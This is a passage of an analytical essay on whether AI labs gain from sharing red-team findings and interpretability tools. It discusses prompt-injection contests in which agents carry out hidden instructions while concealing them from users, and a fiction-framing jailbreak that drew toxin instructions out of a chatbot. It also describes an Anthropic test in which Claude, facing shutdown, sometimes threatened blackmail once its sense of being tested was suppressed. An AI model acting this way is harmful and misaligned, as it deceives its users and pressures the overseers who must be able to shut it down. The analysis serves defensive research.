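A successor contest in late 2025 measured transfer in more detail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success was harder than in the earlier contest because in most scenarios the agent had to carry out the hidden instruction without giving the user any sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

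Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 but 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. Attacks therefore transfer mainly from strong models to weak ones. The earlier contest showed the same pattern with different models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports this pattern, but it isn't independent confirmation, because CAISI, the US government's counterpart to the British institute, helped to analyse the later contest.

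The figures for the strongest model rest on only 44 attacks. Contestants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it to another, which, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge, may make transfer look more common than it is. Even if the true rates are somewhat lower, they are high enough to make pooling worthwhile. Suppose a finding is worth v to each developer whose model has the weakness, and has a chance p of working on each of the other members' models. In a pool of n developers, its expected value is

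v × [1 + (n − 1)p]

The finding is worth 2.8v to a group of five if p is 44%, and 4.2v if p is 81%. A search that costs 2v per finding would therefore lose money for a single company but be profitable for the group. The same numbers apply to leaks, since an attacker who obtains the finding can expect to break at least 2.8 models.

The gains are uneven, however, and a one-for-one swap would be a bad deal for the company with the most robust model. For that company, p is close to zero for findings from weaker models, so it would contribute the most useful attacks and receive few that work on its own model.

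It also matters that every developer makes the repair because, as FAR.AI points out, an attacker refused by one model can move on to the next. If four equally capable models all give out dangerous instructions, repairing three still leaves the attacker with the fourth, so the last repair may do more good than the first three together. For this kind of misuse, the public value of a finding rises faster than the number of developers who act on it. Hijacked agents are different. The victim is the person whose agent reads the malicious web page, so repairing her agent protects her whatever other companies do.

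All this assumes that fixing one weakness makes an attacker's work appreciably harder. In the later contest, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of weaknesses to exploit. If the supply is practically unlimited, sharing any one finding achieves little. But the count includes many near-copies, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One contestant wrote 63 almost identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Training a model to resist that whole family would stop all 63 attacks, instead of the one stopped by blocking a particular wording.

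Publicly describing a type of attack is apparently not enough to produce a lasting fix. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* described several common types in July 2025, and one of them looks like the class that GPT-Red later used very successfully against GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released after the paper came out. However, GPT-Red's version may have been much stronger than the contestants'.

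Developers can make progress over a longer period. Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker of model safety in December, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on hidden instructions, with a compromise rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Argon's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been the most vulnerable model in the contest of late 2025. However, the two tests differ, and Google may have made the improvement without any contest data.

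New contests keep red-team findings current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the hidden-instruction contest between late 2025 and August 2026. The findings from each round lose some of their value when developers train on them, but contestants then have to look for attacks that the newer models do not resist.

### Information hazards

Sharing findings can also create an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the types he distinguished, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something they could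 already have known.

A red-team finding can be a data hazard, an idea hazard and an attention hazard. The exact wording of the novel-scene request is a data hazard, and the observation that fiction gets past the safeguards is an idea hazard. A ranking that names the model with the weakest safeguards is an attention hazard, since attackers can use it to decide where to start. Withholding the prompts therefore removes only some of the risk.

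Bostrom's definition covers the possible harm, but a decision about publication also has to count the benefit to defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare the two. The paper followed an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay argued by analogy with software security, where researchers usually publish flaws after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe asked which features of software make that practice sensible, and whether AI research shares them.

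Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another, or if they can't use it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The novel-scene trick takes so little skill to use that this zone includes almost anyone who hasn't thought of it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway, because if every researcher reasoned like that, everything would come out. They advise asking what rule one would want the whole field to follow.

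Publication helps defenders if they did not already know of the problem, if more people will now work on it, and if a remedy exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws generally meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in the master-key systems of hotels and office buildings are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive the master key from an ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such a flaw was normal in his own field, computer security.

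Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. Their conclusion applies only partly to red-team findings, because their main examples are attacks that exploit human habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. A red-team finding is closer to a software flaw, because the fault is in the model, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once.

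The doubt about whether a complete remedy exists does carry over. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably resist hidden instructions in every form. Dziemian and colleagues take the attacks that work across many models as evidence of a general weakness in how models follow instructions. They recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. An engineer can act on that advice from a general description of the attacks, without seeing any working prompts.

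### How long to wait before publishing

In coordinated disclosure, red-teamers report a finding to the developer first and publish it later. This is meant to keep the defensive benefit of publication while limiting the help to attackers. The developer has time to repair the model before the finding is public, and a reason to hurry because the publication date is set.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analysed how long a vulnerability should be kept secret before it is disclosed. In their model, a public body sets this protected period, and the software maker then chooses when to release a patch. Left alone, the maker typically waits longer than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm from an attack. A shorter protected period makes it patch sooner, and extra time doesn't always produce a better patch.

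*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) examined real patch times and found that software makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw became public. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws.

A simplified example shows why the delay matters. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw themselves. The chance that they have found it after t months is 1 − 0.95^t, and summing this over the months before the repair gives the expected number of exposed months, in which attackers know of a flaw that is still open. There are about 3.3 exposed months if the company fixes the flaw quietly in 12 months, and about 0.3 if a deadline makes it finish in 3. If the finder publishes immediately and the repair takes a month, there is 1 exposed month, because attackers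 know of the flaw from the start. The table repeats the calculation for attackers who are less and more likely to find the flaw.

| Attackers' monthly chance of finding the flaw | Quiet fix after 12 months | Fix within a 3-month deadline | Immediate publication, fix after 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 1.0 | 1 |

At 1%, even a slow, quiet repair leaves less exposure than immediate publication. At 20%, attackers will probably find the flaw during a long silence, so secrecy achieves little. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of software makers, users and a hacker, in which disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for new flaws with little effort. Automation is making flaws in AI models easier to find. In a simulated version of the hidden-instruction contest,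 GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, but attackers with a comparable tool would be more likely to find an undisclosed flaw, as in the lower rows of the table.

The deadline does well in the example because it cuts the repair from 12 months to 3. If the company misses the deadline and takes 6 months, the flaw is exposed for 3.3 months, the same as if the company had kept it quiet and taken 12. Immediate publication depends even more on a fast repair. A rough reading of the software figures suggests it would make the repair only two and a half times as fast. A 12-month repair would then take nearly 5 months, and the flaw would be exposed throughout, compared with 3.3 months if the company kept quiet.

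When a repair is only partial, publishing the details afterwards adds to the exposure. Suppose the model stays in service for a year and the fix stops 80% of attacks, so that each month after the fix in which attackers know of the flaw counts as a fifth of an exposed month. If the company applies the fix after 3 months, the total is about 2.1 exposed months if the finder then publishes the details and 0.9 if they stay secret. Publishing on the deadline is still better than a quiet repair that takes 12 months, which gives 3.3 exposed months, if the company would otherwise have taken that long. The best outcome combines a deadline with secrecy about the working prompts, for example by publishing only the type of flaw and the date of the repair, but outsiders then can't check how partial the repair was.

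Publishing a flaw does more harm when a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version after the developer releases a new one. If nobody can repair those copies, publishing a flaw after 3 months leaves 9.3 months of exposure in the first year, compared with 3.3 if the finder never publishes. How much a new version helps depends on who is running the model. The owner of an agent has good reason to install a version that resists hijacking, and she may learn from the publication that she needs to update, but someone who wants instructions for a toxin will keep the version that provides them.

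### Flaws that affect several developers

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it first to the company that wrote the program. But a tester who finds an adversarial prompt that works on nine models has several companies to tell. Each may want a different form of report, and some may have no way to receive one. If she tells only the company whose model she was testing, the others won't know that their models are still vulnerable.

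Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Testers would describe flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make their reports easier to reproduce and sort. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only conventional security bugs, and would promise legal protection to testers who acted in good faith. Shared infrastructure would then send each report to every organisation the flaw might affect. Longpre and colleagues want reports shared this way because flaws, including techniques for getting past safeguards, transfer between companies' models.

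A common channel would need a rule for when to publish a finding, because companies fix their models at different speeds. If the finding becomes public when the fastest company has fixed its model, attackers can use it on the rest. If everyone waits for the slowest, a company that never fixes its model can block publication indefinitely. A fixed date avoids this, but customers of a company that misses it are exposed to the attack until the model is fixed. The channel would also hold attacks that still work on many models, so a leak would be unusually damaging.

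The contest of late 2025 came close to such an arrangement. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public received the test environment without most of the attacks, and Gray Swan offered to run the full set against a model on request.

This division keeps each company's weaknesses from its competitors, but it also withholds some of the most useful material. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 went to Anthropic and the two institutes, although they also worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. A competitor could ask for its own model to be tested against the full set and learn that it was vulnerable, but having the attacks would help it more in fixing the model.

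The organisers did publish 95 attacks in full. All had succeeded against Qwen, and none had transferred to a closed model. Choosing these was a sensible way to protect the companies that took part, but Qwen's developer can't withdraw the vulnerable copies because the weights are public. Attackers might well have found similar attacks themselves, since anyone can test a downloaded model without being noticed. The risk from publication still fell on people running Qwen, while researchers everywhere gained working examples to study.

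### Biological and chemical findings

The calculations above leave out that the novel-scene finding includes the chatbot's instructions for making a toxin. If the instructions are correct, they remain dangerous even after every developer has repaired its model, so waiting until a deadline would not make them safe to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also supports strict treatment of such findings. Publication helps defenders when it leads to a remedy, but they note that some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine despite long effort. Knowing how to make a weapon may not help anyone defend against it. For example, they point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Any advantage to the attacker matters more when the possible harm is larger.

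Following a chatbot's recipe for a pathogen takes laboratory skill and materials, so many readers could do nothing with it, and a government with a weapons programme may not need it. The most worrying readers are those in between, who could carry out the work but couldn't have designed it. They gain most from exact details, which suggests removing the chatbot's answer from nearly all copies of a report and sharing the working prompt only with the developers who must fix the flaw and the few institutes that can check it.

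Keeping everything secret would make it easier for a developer to leave the weakness in place, so some testers publish the result without the material. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. Publishing that finding alerts developers without giving anyone a method. FAR.AI's announcement gives more detail, naming the two models that failed and stating how little it cost to break them. That may draw some attackers to those models, but the techniques were already public, and the other two developers' results showed that a company could defend against them.

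## Do interpretability results gain value when others use them?

A red-team finding has provided most of its benefit once developers have fixed their models. An interpretability result can stay useful for longer because researchers build further studies on it. It is anti-rival to the extent that those researchers also share something that improves it, such as a correction or a better version of a tool.

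To separate what a tool is worth in itself from what its users add, let v be its value to someone who uses it alone, c the chance that any other user contributes something, and g what a contribution is worth to each of the others. Then

b(n) = v + (n − 1) × c × g

If nobody contributes, c is zero and b stays flat. If the tool saves each group 10 weeks, one user in five contributes, and each contribution saves everyone else half a day, then with 101 users each saves 12 weeks. That makes the tool anti-rival, although 10 of the 12 weeks would have come from sharing it even without contributions. Some uses can also reduce a result's value, because an internal signal that developers use as a training target may stop being good evidence about the model.

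### Features and circuits

A single number inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, summarised in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), is that models pack more concepts into each layer than the layer can keep apart. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero at any moment. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable idea. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma 3 models seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

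A circuit is a group of features or other components that work together on part of a task. If someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has, one circuit might identify the animal as a spider and another might retrieve the fact that spiders have eight legs.

### Shared tools and common objects of study

Training sparse autoencoders for a whole model is expensive, and in 2024 this cost kept most researchers outside the industry from using them widely. In response, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a ready-made set covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of a third with 27 billion. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both the basic and the chatbot versions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing it required storing about 110 petabytes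 of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Few universities could have done that, so many users can do their studies only because the autoencoders were released.

A common set of autoencoders also makes studies easier to compare. Separately trained autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data, so two groups using their own might struggle to tell whether they had found the same feature. With Gemma Scope, both can refer to a feature by its layer and number.

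People can look these features up on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models. Its *Gemma-3-27B* page has a feature browser and a search over written descriptions, so a researcher can search for "fraud" to look for related features. Later users can rely on a description instead of interpreting the feature again, but they also repeat any errors in it, which automatic checks may not catch. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores failed to separate a trained model from one with random weights.

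Tools from different organisations can also make one another more valuable. In 2025 Anthropic released open-source software for tracing circuits. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders, which this kind of analysis needs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that built it, said that Neuronpedia would let visitors use the transcoders to draw their own circuit diagrams. Anthropic's method became more useful because Google DeepMind had prepared a family of models for it.

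It is harder to say how much research this has made possible. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling work on why models hallucinate, on finding secret information stored in a model, and on training safer models, and cites one study of each. The tool's maker chose these examples, and some of the work might have happened without the tool. The second release is the clearest sign that use made the tool more valuable. Google DeepMind trained it with a technique that fixes certain flaws discovered in the first, and the ARENA course, which teaches people to do this kind of research, planned to switch its exercises to the new release.

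### What outsiders added to the Jacobian lens

A tool that Anthropic published in July 2026 is a clearer example of what users contribute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists words that a model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates it with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. While Claude, Anthropic's model, works out the answer, "spider" appears in the list, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6" instead of "8". Anthropic released code for the core methods and a demonstration on Neuronpedia that uses open models.

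At least six papers built on the lens within about four months. Two of them mostly apply it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to study how a chatbot's persona differs between languages, and *J-Comm* (2026) adapts it for communication between AI agents.

The other four gave something back to people who already used the lens or wanted to:

- Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, propose a change that they say makes the lens significantly better at reading the correct intermediate concepts.
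- Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which kinds of internal pattern it picks up most readily.
- *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends it to models of images and video.
- Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, document ways in which it can mislead.

Wang and Reid ran Anthropic's fitting code, unmodified, on two models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. In one of them, the lens at first showed only punctuation for three of the four passes because it was reading across too much of the model. When Wang and Reid aimed it at a nearer target, meaningful words appeared from the second pass on. They also found that two results obtained with the simpler readout from the public demonstration did not hold up under a more careful measurement, which matters to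 anyone who relied on that readout.

Four contributors out of six is a much higher rate than the one in five assumed above. But the count leaves out people who tried the lens and published nothing, so the true rate is probably lower.

The most independent test came from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic had invited outside experts to comment on the work, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes his replication. He and two junior researchers built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using 25 short texts where Anthropic had used 1,000. A rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end processors. When a tool takes so little data and compute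 to build, a clear description is nearly as useful as the tool itself, whereas a description of Gemma Scope would have helped few people without the trained autoencoders.

The replication also produced a new finding. The lens can only show concepts that fit in a single vocabulary unit, and Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese expressions, some of which pack a whole phrase into one unit. On ambiguous sentences such as puns, Nanda and his collaborators saw expressions meaning "what does this mean" appear. When they suppressed the corresponding patterns, the model missed the joke more often. Nanda calls these results preliminary, and he picked the published examples by hand, but he suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar patterns that the lens can't show. If he is right, Anthropic learned something about its own tool that it would have had trouble finding with Claude.

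### Published failures

Negative results can be as useful to other researchers as positive ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and cut back its basic research on them. Suppose ten groups would each have spent six months on the same unpromising idea. If the first group publishes its failure, it doesn't recover its own six months, but it can save the other nine up to 54 months in total.

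Other researchers may also read too much into a failure. The result applies to the tools and tasks tested, and a later version may do better. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions the team's change of priorities but offers the new autoencoders as a useful tool for others. Nanda, whose team reported the disappointing results, wrote in 2026 that sparse autoencoders are useful though limited and flawed, and that he feels much the same about the J-lens. The negative report gave people a reason to test an autoencoder against simpler methods before relying on it, but it evidently didn't end work on autoencoders.

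Some negative results are wrong. In one of Wang and Reid's experiments, removing a single internal direction made no difference to the model's behaviour, which suggested that the direction played no part in it. When they removed ten directions, the behaviour changed. They caught the mistake themselves, but their models are public, so someone else could have caught it too.

### Results on closed models

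Most of the findings by Gurnee and colleagues concern versions of Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release. Outsiders can read these findings and use the code but can't repeat the experiments.

This matters most for results that bear directly on safety. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It never attempts blackmail. However, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" before Claude has written anything, which suggests that Claude has recognised the situation as staged. When the researchers switched off such patterns, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on Claude knowing it was being tested.

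Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation. Switching off the pattern for "fake" may stop Claude from writing the word, and a model that never writes down its suspicion may behave differently for that reason alone. He still expects some real effect beyond this. Researchers could test the explanation by blocking words like "fake" in Claude's output, leaving the internal patterns alone and seeing whether the blackmail returns. Only Anthropic and people it gives access to can run this experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

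What outsiders can do is look for the same phenomena in an open model. The table gives Nanda's results on Qwen.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping one concept for another changes what the model reports | Weak but positive |
| The model holds a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts in several languages | Replicated |
| Reading concepts in text with typos | Replicated |
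| Reading loosely associated concepts | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because his test allowed only one right answer |
| Swapping an intermediate step in factual recall | Unclear, since swapping the final answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He tentatively attributes the two failures to mistakes by his own team or to Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but the original result may also be less general than it looked. A repeat on Claude could rule out some of these explanations, but a repeat on Qwen can't, because any disagreement might come from the difference between the models.

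Disagreements about an open model are easier to settle. Wang and Reid used the same Qwen model as a baseline and gave it a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The lens could follow the idea of Italy through the model, although the riddle never names the country. That is some evidence of an intermediate step in recall, which Nanda's swapping test had left unclear. One riddle doesn't prove much, and the experiments differ, but anyone with enough computing power can run both.

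A company can also run experiments for outsiders. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache asked, in comments on a draft, whether concepts enter Claude's working memory abruptly, as they believe happens in human consciousness. Further analyses showed that Claude's early layers represent an ambiguous input as ambiguous, while later layers quickly settle on one reading. Critics can improve a closed result this way, but the company still chooses whom to invite and which tests to run.

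### Does interpretability also speed up capabilities?

The value of an interpretability result depends partly on who uses it. A developer might use a better understanding of models to make them more powerful, and people who think AI is already advancing too fast would consider that harmful. Researchers debated this at length on the online forum LessWrong in 2023. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* praised the research but argued that there were reasons to keep even this kind of work closed. A later post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, drew replies from both sides.

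The simplest argument for publishing was that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so publication would help the smaller field more. There was also little sign that interpretability had made models more capable. An opponent replied that this was because interpretability did not yet work well. He expected large gains in capability if researchers could explain a game-playing system such as AlphaGo so completely that a programmer could rewrite it by hand. He thought any insight deep enough to help make AI safe would also help make it more capable, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would favour safety.

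The other side answered that this was a reason to withhold particular results, not to be wary of the whole field. Physicists have sometimes kept a finding secret because it was relevant to nuclear weapons, but suppressing physics in general because some of it might be useful for a bomb would achieve little. This distinction helps when researchers can see the danger before they publish, but it is a weaker answer to the opponent's claim that they often discover the use of an insight years later.

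The participants also disagreed about whether existing evidence shows that interpretability research makes people better engineers. One pointed out that university machine learning courses often assign the work of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and took this as a sign that it does. Another thought that teachers choose Olah's work because it is interesting and well presented, and that engineers learn more from advice on debugging. He offered an even bet that none of Olah's interpretability work would make a top-ten reading list compiled from a survey of good engineers. His opponent wanted better odds, and the result would in any case have shown only what engineers like to read, not whether it makes them better engineers.

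Another argument for openness resembles the case for anti-rivalry. One participant quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to cars and programming libraries and argued that "technology becomes good because it is used", since thousands of small complaints and corrections improve a tool in ways that a closed group would struggle to match. He accepted that open tools would probably speed up capabilities, but would still prefer a world where AI was six months further ahead after five years and everyone could look inside their models. That preference depends on the six-month estimate being about right, which he did not try to show, and on people using the tools to check their models as well as to improve them. Another participant suspected that researchers overestimate the benefits of publishing compared with sharing work inside a small group.

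By 2024, publication was normal practice. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 19 of them about this kind of interpretability. They consider such work relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some research on resisting attacks. But they also mention that researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, for safety, and that it also made chatbots more useful.

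*J-Comm* already applies the J-lens outside safety, to the exchange of information between AI agents through their internal states. This might make groups of agents more capable, and also harder to supervise if they wrote fewer messages to one another. Developers could be using the lens in other ways they don't announce, so the shortage of published examples is weak evidence that spillovers are small.

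The limits of what the lens reveals are a better reason to expect small spillovers for now. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Nanda points out that it mainly shows what a model is keeping track of, and little about how the model computes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that it works mostly on single words or parts of words, and best in a limited range of layers. An engineer could not rebuild any part of Claude from such readings, so the lens falls far short of the AlphaGo standard that worried the opponent of publishing in 2023. By that opponent's reasoning, the lens should also do little for safety. Nanda disagrees. He expects it to be moderately useful for auditing Gemini, Google's model, because an auditor often needs only a hint about what to investigate next.

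## Does a company gain or lose by producing research that rivals can use?

Anthropic paid to develop the J-lens, and Google DeepMind can now use it to audit Gemini. Anthropic also benefited, because Nanda's replication suggested a limit of the tool that would have been hard to find with Claude. But this wasn't guaranteed when Anthropic published, and another kind of finding might have brought it no benefit. Whether a company gains from such research depends on how much of the benefit reaches it and what it loses when a rival benefits too.

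### Private returns and private costs

The most direct benefit is a better product. A lab that learns of the novel-scene trick can fix its own chatbot whether or not it tells anyone. Other benefits require some publicity. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract staff and customers. Regulators may also adopt a good test that a company publishes, and that company will probably find the standard easier to meet than its competitors do. Finally, a serious accident at one company could scare customers away from all of them or lead to strict new rules, so each company gains something when its rivals are safer.

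Customers pay for only part of the benefit of safer AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so it is hard to charge more for a safer one. Some of the harm from unsafe models also falls on people who aren't customers, much as faulty car brakes endanger pedestrians. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may spend too little because the firms and their customers keep part of the benefit.

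Reputation can give companies some reason to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices to create reputational pressure on them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers set the grades, based largely on public policies, research and disclosures. Publishing can therefore improve a company's grade. However, a company can often get credit for a finding by announcing the conclusion and keeping the method secret, so reputational pressure rewards visible research more reliably than research that rivals can use.

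A company that shares its safety research may lose customers to rivals, who can use the findings to improve their products without doing the work themselves. Safety research can also embarrass the company that produces it, since it often shows that the company's own product misbehaves. When Anthropic reported that Claude had attempted blackmail in tests, one participant in an online debate complained that the press had punished the only company to publish such research openly. A written record that a company knew about a flaw could also help someone who later sues it.

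Sharing in confidence avoids some of these drawbacks but adds the risk of a leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a software company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. The company claimed that CERT had passed its reports to outsiders, including potential competitors. If leaked, a report on an AI model's weaknesses could show rivals how the developer trains or monitors it.

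### Four labs with one finding each

To see how these returns and costs interact, suppose four labs can each produce a different finding at a cost of 5. A finding is worth 6 to any lab that has it, and the lab that produced it loses 1 for each rival that gets it. The table gives one lab's net payoff.

| What the lab does | The other three share their findings | The other three withhold them |
|---|---|---|
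| Makes a finding and shares it | 16 | −2 |
| Makes a finding and withholds it | 19 | 1 |
| Makes nothing | 18 | 0 |

If all four labs share, each has four findings worth 24 in total, pays 5 for its own, and loses 3 to its rivals, which leaves 16. If all withhold, each has one finding worth 6 that cost 5, which leaves 1. Every lab would prefer the first outcome, but a lab that withholds while the others share avoids the loss of 3 and gets 19. Withholding also leaves a lab 3 better off if the others withhold, so labs that each follow their own interest all end up with 1.

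Withholding differs somewhat from free-riding, where a lab does no research and relies on everyone else's. In the example, a lab that free-rides gains 18. That is more than it would gain by sharing a finding but less than by withholding one, because a finding is still worth making for the lab's own use. If a finding cost 7 instead of 5, no lab would make one just for itself, but all four would still gain 14 each if every lab made a finding and shared it.

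Exploratory research is the safety research most likely to be undersupplied, since it is expensive at the start and its results spread easily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these two features are probably causing an undersupply now. They are also the standard reasons for public research grants.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help rivals cooperate, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is easier when the shared gain is large (here 16) and when the outcome is bad if nobody cooperates (here only 1). It is also easier when a company loses little by cooperating alone (here 3, the difference between 1 and −2) and gains little by exploiting the others (also 3). The fifth condition is trust, which wouldn't help in a single round because withholding leaves a lab 3 better off whatever it believes about the others. Trust starts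 to matter when each lab's access depends on what it contributes.

### Pools, prices and compulsory publication

A pool that admits only contributors creates that dependence. A lab now chooses between 16 inside the pool and 1 outside, and making nothing gets it 0. The difficulty is that a lab might join and then hold its finding back. Suppose the pool inspects contributions before handing anything out, and catches a withholder with probability q. A lab that tries it can expect

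19 − 18q

which is less than 16 once q exceeds one in six. The pool can also punish a withholder later. If the others shut it out, it loses 15 in every later round, for a gain of 3 in one.

So the pool doesn't need to be very good at detecting withheld findings if it knows that each lab has a finding to share. In practice it won't know this, because a lab with nothing to report this quarter looks just like one that is holding something back, and a lab with two findings can share only the minor one. Detection is probably easiest where members test each other's models, because a lab that has quietly fixed a widespread flaw will stand out. It is harder in interpretability, where a new tool may leave no trace in the product.

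*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies the related question of how fast two profit-maximising firms choose to develop AI. The threat that both will race in the future can give each a reason to hold back now, but they may still race if each expects the other to. Similarly, if each lab expects the rest to withhold their research, none has a reason to start sharing.

Labs could also sell their findings. The maker loses 1 when a rival gets a finding and the rival gains 6, so any price between 1 and 6 leaves both better off. But a buyer can't judge a red-team finding until it has seen the prompt, and by then it has no need to pay. An intermediary could avoid this problem by testing the prompt on the buyer's model and reporting only the success rate.

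A government might instead require labs to publish whatever they find. A lab would then gain 6 from each finding, spend 5 to produce it and lose 3 to its three rivals, for a net loss of 2. Labs would stop making findings, and everyone would get 0, which is less than under complete secrecy. Production would resume if a subsidy covered at least 2 per finding, or if the loss per rival were no more than 1/3, because the total loss to rivals would then be no more than the 1 that the lab earns after expenses.

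These figures are for research that is barely worth doing. A finding worth 9 to its maker, perhaps because it fixes a flaw that would otherwise delay a launch, would still earn 1 under compulsory publication. The rule therefore mainly discourages optional research. It also gives companies a reason to describe safety work as product development, which would be easy when a method makes models both safer and more useful.

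The subsidy looks cheap in the example, where eight units buy four findings that leave the labs 64 units better off before counting the subsidy. But whoever pays it has to estimate the shortfall, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate it. If the payment is a fixed sum per published finding, companies can also split one result into three and be paid three times.

### When a rival's accident hurts everyone

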